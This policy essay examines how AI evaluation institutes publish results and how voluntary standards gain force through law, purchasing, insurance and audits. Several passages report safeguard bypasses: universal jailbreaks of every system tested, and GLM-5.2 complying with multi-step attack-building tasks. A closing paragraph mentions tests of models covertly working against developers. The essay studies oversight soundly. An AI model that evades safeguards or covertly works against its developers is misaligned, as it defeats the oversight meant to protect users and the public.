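AI institutes are most free to name models in their published results when developers have already published those models. NIST lists "rapid-fire" evaluations of Chinese models among the work of its centre, CAISI. CAISI assessed several DeepSeek models in 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking in November of that year, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared in July, a month after the model's release. The evaluators downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers. They reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set the model up properly, then compared it with named American models. The table gives some of the scores as percentages.

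| Test | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks from known browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Solving hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

Z.ai said GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Euro NCAP gives car buyers the same kind of check on companies' claims.

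CAISI also found a gap in the model's safeguards that resembles the weak side of the RAV4. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten multi-step tasks that involved building attacks. The openly malicious requests were private, so Z.ai could not have trained the model on them, but it may have prepared the model for requests of that kind.

These assessments also name American models, so relying on developers' consent does not rule out comparing their models. But CAISI measured the American models' abilities using versions that ordinary customers cannot get, with some safeguards switched off. It also published the scores in a report about a Chinese competitor, where they made the American companies look good. NIST's announcement of CAISI's 2025 DeepSeek evaluation quoted Lutnick as saying that the evaluation made clear "that American AI dominates".

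Such statements give foreign buyers a reason to suspect the centre of favouring American companies, even if its measurements are sound. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the public tests, which helps to allay that suspicion. The assessment also includes findings in the model's favour, such as that none of the publicly available attacks CAISI tried could hijack it. But outsiders cannot check the private tests or find out how American models would fare in a report devoted to their faults.

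On 14 August 2026, about a month after CAISI's assessment appeared, Z.ai said it would delay publishing the parameters of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks to test and strengthen the model's security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai attributed the delay to the new model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. The timing would also fit a reaction to CAISI's findings, but nothing public connects them to the delay.

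### What the British institute names

The UK institute published its first trends report in December 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the institute had got round the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of harmful request, had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. Protection varied widely between systems. The report did not name the models, so a bank choosing a supplier could not use it to find out whose safeguards took longer to break.

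Raconteur reported that the institute also tested 22 anonymised models with 1.8 million attempts to make them misbehave. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 29. Because the models were anonymised, a company whose models accounted for most of the failures would have shared the blame with all its competitors, and a company with much safer models would have received no credit.

The institute names models in some reports. In late 2024 it published detailed evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it had tested jointly with its American counterpart before release. In April 2026 it published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The law firm Stephenson Harwood pointed out that the institute could compare Mythos with earlier systems on equal terms because it had run the same kinds of cyber test since 2023.

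A month later the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos had outperformed GPT-5.5. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the new version completed one simulated cyberattack in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. So the institute has publicly ranked the products of two companies it depends on for access.

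But these rankings measured ability. A high score in hacking is evidence that a model could do harm, yet it can also attract the many businesses that want the model best at finding flaws in software. Publishing only ability scores could therefore encourage developers to make their models more dangerous. A ranking of safeguards would be closer to a car crash test, because a low score would embarrass the developer without attracting customers.

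The British institute has named models mainly when reporting on their abilities, and its broad comparison of safeguards did not name them. Dependence on developers would explain this pattern, but there are exceptions. The 2024 evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet described several ways round the model's safeguards, and CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 compared its safeguards with those of named American models. No developer is publicly known to have vetoed a result. But a company would not need a veto if the institute already avoided embarrassing it, and outsiders could not tell from the reports which had happened.

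NIST also relies on developers to submit their face recognition products, but it publishes every result by name, so consent alone does not explain the difference between face recognition and AI testing. NIST's 2019 study included 99 developers, so losing one would hardly have mattered. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. If an institute tests five of them and one leaves in protest at a bad result, the institute loses a fifth of its coverage, perhaps including the most dangerous model.

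### The case for keeping results private

Some findings would be dangerous to publish. A working jailbreak would help attackers until the developer blocked it, and examples of a model's answers about pathogens could be harmful even afterwards. If the model is closed, an institute can delay publishing a jailbreak until the company has changed the version on its servers. Older copies of an open-weight model remain in use after a new version is released, so it may never be safe to publish a jailbreak that works on them.

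Private testing may also lead to faster repairs, like those OpenAI made to GPT-5 before its release. A company has more reason to hand over an unfinished model, or one without safeguards, if bad results will stay private. If every early fault became public, companies might submit only finished models, leaving little time to change them.

These reasons justify withholding details and delaying publication, but not keeping the models anonymous permanently. An institute could name a model and report that defeating its safeguards took four hours, without describing the method. That figure would be useful to buyers and of very little help to attackers.

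Euro NCAP keeps some test results private if the manufacturer fixes the fault. When a test reveals an unexpected fault, the manufacturer can ask for another test if the original took place no later than four months after the first deliveries to customers. The manufacturer must find the cause, change its production line, arrange a recall or similar remedy for cars already on the road, and pay for the work. The new result then replaces the old one, which Euro NCAP does not publish. Euro NCAP can also hold back results while it investigates a failure of safety equipment, and it keeps manufacturers' technical data confidential.

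An AI institute could offer similar terms. If it found a serious jailbreak 20 days before a launch, it could tell the developer privately, test the repaired model and publish the second result under the company's name. It might also record that the first version had failed. That would be stricter than Euro NCAP's rule, but it would show buyers which companies rely on the institute to find their mistakes.

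Developers would have to accept these terms before testing began, since a company that already knew its result would agree to publication only if it had done well. A company that expected a bad result could still refuse to take part. If a carmaker refuses, Euro NCAP can test the car anyway, but an AI institute cannot test an unreleased closed model without the developer's cooperation. It could publish a list of the companies that had accepted, as NIST in effect does, and leave buyers to judge the rest. The list would put little pressure on a company whose customers ignored it, unless a law or contract made the institute's result a condition of doing business.

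## How citation gives a voluntary standard legal force

A legislature can make a voluntary standard binding by citing it in a law. The body that wrote the standard needs no powers of its own, because the law supplies the penalty.

The wording of the law that cites a standard determines how much force the standard gains. The law can require companies to follow the standard, presume that companies that follow it have obeyed the law, protect those companies from some penalties, or only require companies to explain how they use it.

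### Four ways to cite a standard

Adoption by reference makes a standard legally binding without reprinting its text. ASTM International, a private standards organisation, wrote F963, a voluntary safety standard for toys. In 2008 the US Congress made it compulsory. The Consumer Product Safety Commission enforces it, and companies cannot lawfully sell toys in the United States that don't meet it. American drug law has long treated the US Pharmacopeia, another privately written text, in a similar way.

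Legislators who adopt a standard also have to decide how revisions to it take effect. American federal agencies normally adopt one dated edition, and later editions have no legal effect until the agencies adopt them too. Congress chose a faster process for toys. When ASTM notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission of a revision, the new text becomes law after 180 days unless the commission finds within 90 days that it would not improve safety. A law on AI testing would need a process at least as fast. If it named a dated edition of a cyber test, developers might still have to run that test long after every new model could complete it.

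A presumption of conformity leaves companies more choice. The law sets a broad requirement, for example that a machine must be safe, and a standard fills in the technical detail. The law then presumes that a manufacturer who follows the standard has met the requirement. The European Union uses this method for many products. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a "harmonised standard", committees of experts draft it, and the presumption begins when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. National authorities enforce the law and can still act against a product that follows the standard but turns out to be dangerous.

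A manufacturer may ignore a harmonised standard, but must then show in some other way that its product complies with the law. If following the standard costs €100,000 and justifying a different design costs €300,000, the different design must bring the company more than €200,000 in other benefits to be worthwhile. Most companies will therefore follow the standard even though it is voluntary.

Under a safe harbour, a company that follows a named standard gains protection from some liability or penalty. The legislature chooses the standard, and a company invokes the protection only after a prosecutor or an injured person has accused it of wrongdoing. A court then decides whether the company followed the standard closely enough. Ignoring the standard is not itself an offence, but it deprives the company of this defence, so the incentive to follow the standard depends on how serious the threat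 of liability is.

The weakest form of citation is a law that requires companies to consider recognised standards or disclose how they use them. A regulator or attorney general can punish a company that discloses nothing, but a company that admits to following no standard has complied and faces consequences only if customers, investors or journalists object.

| Form | Who writes the standard | Who cites it | Who enforces | Cost of refusing the standard |
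|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption by reference | Often a private body | Legislature or agency | Regulator | Fines, or no lawful sales |
| Presumption of conformity | Standards body, often at a government's request | Legislature or government | Regulator and courts | Proving compliance another way |
| Safe harbour | Any body the law names | Legislature | Court, once someone makes a claim | Loss of a defence |
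| Duty to consider or disclose | Any recognised body | Legislature | Regulator or attorney general | Public explanation |

### The sardines dispute

The Codex Alimentarius is a collection of international food standards on matters such as additives, pesticide residues, ingredients and labels. In the early 1960s, two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the WHO, set up the commission that writes them. The commission has no inspectors and cannot punish anyone. Governments could ignore its standards fairly freely until 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) began work and two of its agreements gave the standards legal weight.

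The first agreement covers measures to protect health, including food safety, and names the Codex. A government whose food-safety rule conforms to a Codex standard is presumed to comply with the agreement. A government that wants a stricter rule needs a scientific justification. The second agreement covers other technical regulations, such as rules on labels, and doesn't name the Codex. It requires governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for them, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim.

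Peru used the second agreement to challenge a European rule on the names of fish. A 1989 regulation allowed companies in the European Communities to sell preserved fish as "sardines" only if it was *Sardina pilchardus*, a species found mainly around Europe and North Africa. Peru exported a related Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*. A 1978 Codex standard also reserved the plain name "sardines" for the European species, but it let companies sell about twenty other species as "sardines" if they added a country, region or species name. A Peruvian company could therefore sell its fish as "Peruvian sardines" or "Pacific sardines".

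Peru brought its case in 2001. A WTO panel ruled in its favour in May 2002, and the Appellate Body, which heard appeals, upheld the result that September. The Europeans had several defences:

| European argument | Appellate Body's answer |
|---|---|
| The regulation was older than the WTO agreement | The duty also covers older regulations that are still in force |
| The Codex commission had not shown that it adopted the standard by consensus | The agreement does not require consensus |
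| The regulation already used the Codex standard as a basis, since both reserved the plain name for the European species | A rule cannot be based on a standard that it contradicts, and the regulation banned names that the Codex allowed |
| "Pacific sardines" would mislead European shoppers | Peru had shown that the Codex labels were an effective and appropriate way to inform them |

Peru could have lost on the last point. The panel had made the Europeans prove that the Codex standard was unsuitable, but the Appellate Body said this was a mistake and that Peru, as the complaining country, had to prove it suitable. Peru still won, because the evidence did not show that European consumers took "sardines" to mean only *Sardina pilchardus*, and a label naming the country or species would tell them what was in the tin.

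In 2003 the European Union changed its regulation to let companies sell other species as "sardines" if the label added the scientific name, and Peru accepted this as a settlement. A voluntary standard helped change the law of an economy much larger than Peru's, although the commission that wrote the standard had no part in enforcing it.

The Codex standard mattered because a WTO agreement cited it, but a government can still refuse to comply if it is willing to accept trade retaliation. The European Communities banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, although Codex had set safe limits for several of those hormones. They lost a WTO case in 1998 because they had no adequate risk assessment to support the stricter rule. They kept the ban, and the United States imposed 100% tariffs on European goods worth $116.8 million a year.

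Trade law would not give the same weight to the testing guidance that ten governments agreed in July 2026. In a later dispute, about tuna labels, the Appellate Body ruled that an international standards body must be open to all WTO members. The ten governments' network probably would not qualify. In addition, the agreement on technical regulations covers goods, while companies usually sell access to AI models as a service. If ISO adopted the guidance, that would solve the membership problem, but the agreement still would not cover services.

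### NIST's framework in Colorado and Texas

In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It divides risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that uses software to predict which patients will deteriorate might put a named doctor in charge, list the ways a wrong prediction could hurt someone, measure the software's errors and decide what to fix. The framework sets no limit on errors, so two hospitals could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same software.

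Colorado's AI Act of 2024 gave NIST's framework legal weight. Organisations using AI for decisions such as those about jobs, loans and housing had to take reasonable care, and they could demonstrate it with a risk management programme consistent with the framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

Colorado has since replaced the law containing that citation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it. It drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programme and the related defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Instead, organisations must tell people when AI materially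 influences such a decision, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* mentions neither NIST nor any other risk framework, so NIST's framework lost its legal role in Colorado even though its text stayed the same and NIST had no say in the change.

Texas still cites NIST in the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which has been in force since January 2026. The act bans certain uses of AI, such as developing a system intended to incite people to suicide or crime. A company is not liable if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 supplement to the framework, or with another nationally or internationally recognised risk framework.

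This safe harbour is narrow. A company that follows NIST's profile is protected only if it finds the violation itself, and one that does so through a user's complaint or its own adversarial testing is protected without following any framework. Most of the bans apply only to intentional violations, which careful companies are unlikely to commit anyway.

The penalties add little pressure. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. A violation that the company cannot correct carries a fine of $80,000 to $200,000. Suppose a risk programme costs $500,000 a year and the company expects a 5% chance each year of one $200,000 fine. Eliminating that risk would be worth $10,000 a year, so the company would need some other reason to pay for the programme.

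Neither Colorado nor Texas cited the work of an evaluation institute. NIST finished the framework ten months before the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute. The profile came later, but both documents are general guides to managing risk, whereas the institute specialises in testing models for dangerous abilities.

### The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois

Three states have laws that require developers of the most advanced AI models to disclose how they approach recognised standards. These laws mainly regulate developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires each large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating national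 standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices.

The office of the Governor of California (2025) summarised this as a duty to describe how the company "has incorporated" such standards. The statute requires less than that, because a developer that had adopted no standards could still describe an approach by writing that it reviews new standards every year and adopts those it finds useful.

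New York's legislature passed its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before it became final. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the final signature to 27 March 2026 and the law's start to 1 January 2027. The amendment, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the original text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the new version, like California's law, requires a large developer's framework to cover national and international standards and industry best practices.

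Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is largely modelled on the other two laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its wording on standards is almost the same as theirs. From 2028, a large developer must also comply with the framework it publishes and hire an independent auditor each year to check that it does.

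A voluntary test method could become enforceable in Illinois when a developer cites it in its own framework. Suppose a developer writes that it will follow AI 800-2, the draft guidelines on automated benchmarks from NIST's testing centre, and keep its final test questions separate from those it uses for tuning. The developer doesn't have to make this commitment, but once it does, Illinois law requires it to follow through. The auditor must describe any material deviation, and the developer must publish the audit report with appropriate redactions. Under the version of the bill that the state senate passed, published by the Illinois General Assembly, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

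The developer can still withdraw the promise, but it has to publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days, so the withdrawal would be visible. The auditor would then check the developer against the weaker text. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming that companies comply "with their own standards", but the audits do not test whether those standards are good.

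Illinois also lets developers follow a federal document in place of some or all of the state's rules. State officials can designate federal laws, regulations or guidance with requirements at least equivalent to the state's own. A developer that chooses this option counts as complying with state law to the extent that it follows the federal document, and breaks state law if it doesn't. New York has a more limited version for incident reporting, where a state office may approve federal laws or guidance as alternatives, according to Davis Polk.

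NIST's testing centre could in principle write a federal document that Illinois would then enforce. But the Illinois law requires that document to make independent audits compulsory. The ten practices for AI agents that the centre issued with two other agencies in October 2026 are voluntary, so they could hardly meet that condition. Congress or a federal regulator would have to impose the audits first.

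The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill introduced in February 2026, comes closer to citing an evaluation institute. It would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, from certain causes. To qualify, the developer would have to publish and follow a safety protocol, publish a report on each model, and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

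A developer with a similar protocol of its own could qualify by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models. The agreement would have to let the government publish information about its evaluations of models already released to the public. CAISI's agreements with developers meet the first requirement, testing by a federal agency, though the bill does not name the centre.

Such a safe harbour could be far more valuable than the one in Texas. A developer that estimated a 0.1% chance each year of facing a $1 billion claim would value full protection at $1 million a year. The bill would also make it easier for the centre to resume publishing its safety reports. But it would reward developers for granting access even if their models did badly in every evaluation, and people harmed by those models could lose the chance of compensation.

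### Europe's code of practice

The EU AI Act uses a code of practice as a temporary text until harmonised standards are ready. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but leaves out most of the detail. The code, published in July 2025, supplies that detail. The EU AI Office organised the drafting, independent experts led it, and about a thousand people and organisations took part.

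Developers can rely on the code to show that they comply until a harmonised standard replaces it. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, and can expect more requests for information because officials know less about how it manages risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta still has to obey the Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

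The code is stricter than the American disclosure rules. Its signatories must give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. In Illinois, the developer decides what its framework promises on each topic.

The AI Office is the best example so far of an evaluation institute helping to shape a text with legal effect. But it also enforces the EU AI Act, so we can't infer much from its success about what an institute without powers could achieve.

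| Provision | What it cites | Does it cite an evaluation institute's work? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 law, now replaced | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | No |
| Colorado's law from January 2027 | No risk framework | No |
| Texas safe harbour | NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework | No |
| California, New York and Illinois disclosure duties | National and international standards, industry best practices | Not by name |
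| Illinois and New York alternatives for incident reporting | Federal laws or guidance that officials choose | Possible, but the laws name none |
| Illinois liability bill | Agreements for evaluation by a federal agency | In substance, but not by name |
| EU AI Act | Code of practice and harmonised standards | The AI Office, a regulator, organised the code |

### Objections to citing outside standards

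Voters cannot remove the members of an ASTM committee or the staff of an evaluation institute. A law that adopts whatever they write gives them a share of the legislature's power. Many members of standards committees also work for the companies that will have to comply. The usual reply is that elected legislators choose to cite the standard and can stop citing it, as Colorado's did. Citing a dated edition also lets legislators read the text before adopting it.

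That reply works less well when the law refers to future versions. The Texas safe harbour depends on the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, so NIST can change the conditions of a Texas defence without a vote in Texas. Politicians can also influence NIST. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the risk framework. Congress's arrangement for toys is a reasonable compromise, because a public agency has 90 days to reject each revision of the standard.

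Legal force can also change how people write standards. The sardines ruling meant that a government could lose a trade case over a Codex standard it had voted against. Governments were already fighting over the commission's decisions, and it had approved the hormone limits in 1995 by 33 votes to 29. In 2012 it approved limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes livestock leaner, by 69 votes to 67. If several states made an institute's test methods law, the institute could expect developers to lobby over them, which they have little reason to do while the methods are voluntary.

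Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, compares three possible groups of countries that could write AI safety standards. Fort rates the narrowest group, made up of the governments and the EU that signed a declaration at the 2024 Seoul summit, high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and gives a globally inclusive body the opposite ratings. This suggests dividing the work, with institutes drafting test methods quickly and a wider body deciding which of them deserve legal force. However, the second stage would take longer, and the methods might be out of date by the time it finished.

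Slow standard-setting is already a problem in Europe. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to produce harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for those systems, partly because the standards were not ready. Fort notes that ISO and the IEC typically revise their standards every five years, although a committee can start sooner. The code of practice took less than a year to draft, and the ten governments' testing guidance took seven months. Neither needed the formal votes that give an ISO standard its wide acceptance.

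Standards bodies often charge for copies, so people may have to pay to read a text that has legal consequences. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission should have released several harmonised standards, including some for toys, because the public had an overriding interest in reading them. Evaluation institutes have an advantage here because government funding lets them publish their methods for free.

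The most important objection for the American frontier laws is that companies can easily claim to follow a vague standard. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

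These scores are based on what the companies had put in writing in 2025, which may differ from what they do, and the researchers chose demanding criteria. But companies could improve by adopting practices that others already use. A framework that matched the best company on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Penalties for breaking a framework could make frameworks even vaguer. A developer that promises to test every model for ten days with its safeguards off breaks its promise if it tests for nine, but one that promises "appropriate" testing can defend almost anything. If both face the same $1 million penalty, their lawyers will recommend the vaguer wording. The Illinois law also bans materially misleading statements about how a developer follows its framework, but a vague promise isn't necessarily misleading.

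An institute can reduce this problem by writing methods precise enough for an auditor to check. A developer's claim to follow AI 800-2 would give an auditor specific steps to check, whereas a claim to follow "best practice" gives almost none. A law would still have to require or reward use of the method, because a developer that prefers vague language can decline to mention it. A California bill, SB 813, would give the job of writing standards to a new state commission rather than an existing institute. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the commission would write two sets of standards for AI auditors, one to check whether a model meets the state's legal requirements and a more advanced one to recognise models that go well beyond them.

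## How buyers, insurers, auditors and courts enforce standards

A buyer can press companies to follow a voluntary standard by refusing to buy products that don't meet it. Insurers can apply similar pressure by charging more for cover, auditors by issuing an unfavourable report, and courts by awarding damages. All of them can do this without a new law, but they need a test they can trust. British builders, councils and residents did not have one before the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

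### The WHO's list of medicines

National regulators decide which medicines a company may sell in their countries, and the WHO cannot license or ban a medicine. In 2001 cheap generic HIV drugs were coming onto the market, and many poorer countries lacked regulators able to check them. The WHO began assessing medicines so that United Nations agencies would know which to buy, a process it calls prequalification.

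The WHO publishes a list of the medicines it wants to assess. A manufacturer that chooses to apply sends a dossier on the medicine's ingredients, production, stability and effects. For a generic, the dossier normally includes a study showing that the body absorbs the copy much as it absorbs the original. Assessors, many of them from national regulators, review the dossier, and inspectors visit the factory and often the laboratory that ran the study. If everything meets the WHO's standards, it adds the medicine to a public list of approved products. The WHO keeps inspecting factories and can remove a medicine from that list. In 2004 it removed several HIV drugs made by the Indian companies Cipla and Ranbaxy after inspectors found problems in the laboratory studies behind them.

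Manufacturers do not have to apply for WHO prequalification. But the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria pays for much of the treatment for these diseases in poorer countries. With limited exceptions, recipients can use its money to buy medicines for the three diseases only if the WHO has prequalified them or a regulator with high standards, such as the American or European one, has approved them. Suppose a manufacturer must spend $2 million on studies and equipment to prequalify a medicine, and prequalification brings a 40% chance of contracts worth $10 million in profit. The expected profit from those contracts is $4 million, twice the cost of applying. Without the buyers' rule, the same spending might earn almost nothing, because patients cannot tell a good tablet from a bad one.

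By the end of 2012 the list held more than 300 medicines. An assessment published by the WHO in 2019 estimated the market for prequalified products, which by then included vaccines and diagnostic tests, at about $3.5 billion a year. Ellen 't Hoen and colleagues, in *A Quiet Revolution in Global Public Health* (2014), credited the programme with improving the quality of medicines that millions of people take. A 2008 WHO survey of malaria medicines in six African countries provides some direct evidence for this. About 28% of the samples that were fully tested failed to meet quality specifications, but only about 4% of the prequalified samples did. Some of that gap may be because better manufacturers were more likely to apply.

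The WHO charges manufacturers fees, so they are in a sense its clients. But the buyers decide whose assessment counts, so a manufacturer that dislikes the WHO's findings can't win a contract by hiring a more lenient assessor.

### What the American government's purchasing agreement requires

In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs central purchasing for federal agencies, evaluate AI systems. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes work on USAi, a platform where agencies can try and adopt AI. CAISI is to help write guidelines for testing a system before an agency deploys it and build tools to measure its performance afterwards. GSA also announced help with choosing and interpreting benchmarks, hands-on tests in real federal work, and checklists that other agencies can use.

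Neither announcement mentions requiring companies to submit models or agencies to reject models that do badly. An agency "can use" the checklists, and presumably can also ignore them. The agreement therefore gives federal buyers something like the WHO's assessments without the Global Fund's rule. The government could add a similar rule through its contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments include auditing requirements in their purchasing, with particularly strong ones for systems used in areas such as health and defence.

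Such a rule would work less well for the most advanced models than for medicines. The Global Fund can often choose between several makers of the same tablet, but an agency that turns down one of the few leading AI developers may have to accept a weaker model. Like other buyers, agencies also have little reason of their own to pay to protect strangers from a model's misuse. The GSA agreement covers performance, security and functionality in federal employees' work.

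British purchasing could give the UK institute a similar role. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, suggest that the institute help set requirements for firms that test AI used in critical national infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), which checks the competence of laboratories and certifiers, would then certify the firms that met them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concede that ministers would first have to widen the institute's remit.

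### How insurers gave an electrical mark its force

American insurers paid for many of the fires that early electric wiring caused. They sent William Merrill, an electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. In 1894 Merrill opened a laboratory in Chicago with the insurers' backing, and it grew into Underwriters Laboratories (UL). UL tested products, wrote standards for them and let manufacturers put its mark on those that passed. Its inspectors also visited factories to check that the products on sale matched the samples it had tested.

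The mark helped insurers decide what to cover and how much to charge. Suppose an insurer charges a warehouse $1,000 a year if its electrical equipment has the mark and $1,300 if it doesn't. Marked equipment saves the owner $3,000 over ten years, so the owner would pay up to that much extra for it. Manufacturers then have a reason to get the mark even if they never deal with the insurer.

Building codes later made the mark even harder to avoid. Insurers helped produce the first National Electrical Code in 1897, and cities and states gradually made it law. Under the code, a local official must approve electrical equipment, usually on evidence that a recognised laboratory has tested and listed it. Federal workplace rules require similar certification for much of the equipment employers use. No general federal law requires a toaster to carry UL's mark, but many shops won't stock one without a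 mark from UL or a competing laboratory.

Companies fought over the code once it had this much influence. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires, recruited people to pack a meeting of the association that publishes the code. Attendees voted 394 to 390 against approving plastic conduit. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the US Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law could apply to this kind of vote-packing.

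AI insurers do not yet have an equivalent of the UL mark. The reinsurer Munich Re, which has covered the performance of AI systems since 2018, examines the systems itself. Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, also assesses a customer's model before covering it. The AI Underwriting Company came closer to UL's approach by writing a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and linking certification to insurance. The standard draws on NIST's risk management framework, which gives NIST some indirect influence. But these policies mainly cover losses from a particular product, such as a customer-service agent that promises refunds its owner never authorised. None of the three schemes grew out of an evaluation institute's tests of dangerous abilities.

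Other insurers have tried to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to ask how well a company tests for it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions, and to require frontier developers that sell to government to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

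Insurers also know much less about AI catastrophes than Merrill's backers knew about fires. If one kind of wiring causes 20 fires a year in 10,000 buildings and another causes 10, an insurer can soon work out a fair discount for the safer kind. A disaster that might happen once in 50 years leaves no such record, and its cost could exceed everything the developer and its insurer own. An institute's tests could partly make up for the missing claims data, but only if somebody showed that models with worse results cause larger losses.

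### Auditors without an agreed standard

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 relies on auditors that the AI companies hire. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports. Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding".

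The companies and the administration agreed the first deadlines on 3 December. Each company must hire its auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company must have the standards that the auditor would presumably check. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the audits themselves have no deadline.

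The accord does not choose a common test method, auditor or standard of independence. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that auditors need no particular qualifications and nobody has to publish their reports. The companies are to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so the businesses under audit will write at least some of the rules. The text also leaves room for legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

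Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well their public conduct matched an earlier set of promises to the White House, the eight voluntary commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and the average was 54%. Companies may have kept some promises without saying so, but outsiders could not have checked those.

OpenAI's first assessments under the new accord show how much the terms can vary. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will work with the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company linking this work to its commitments under the accord. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.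 Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

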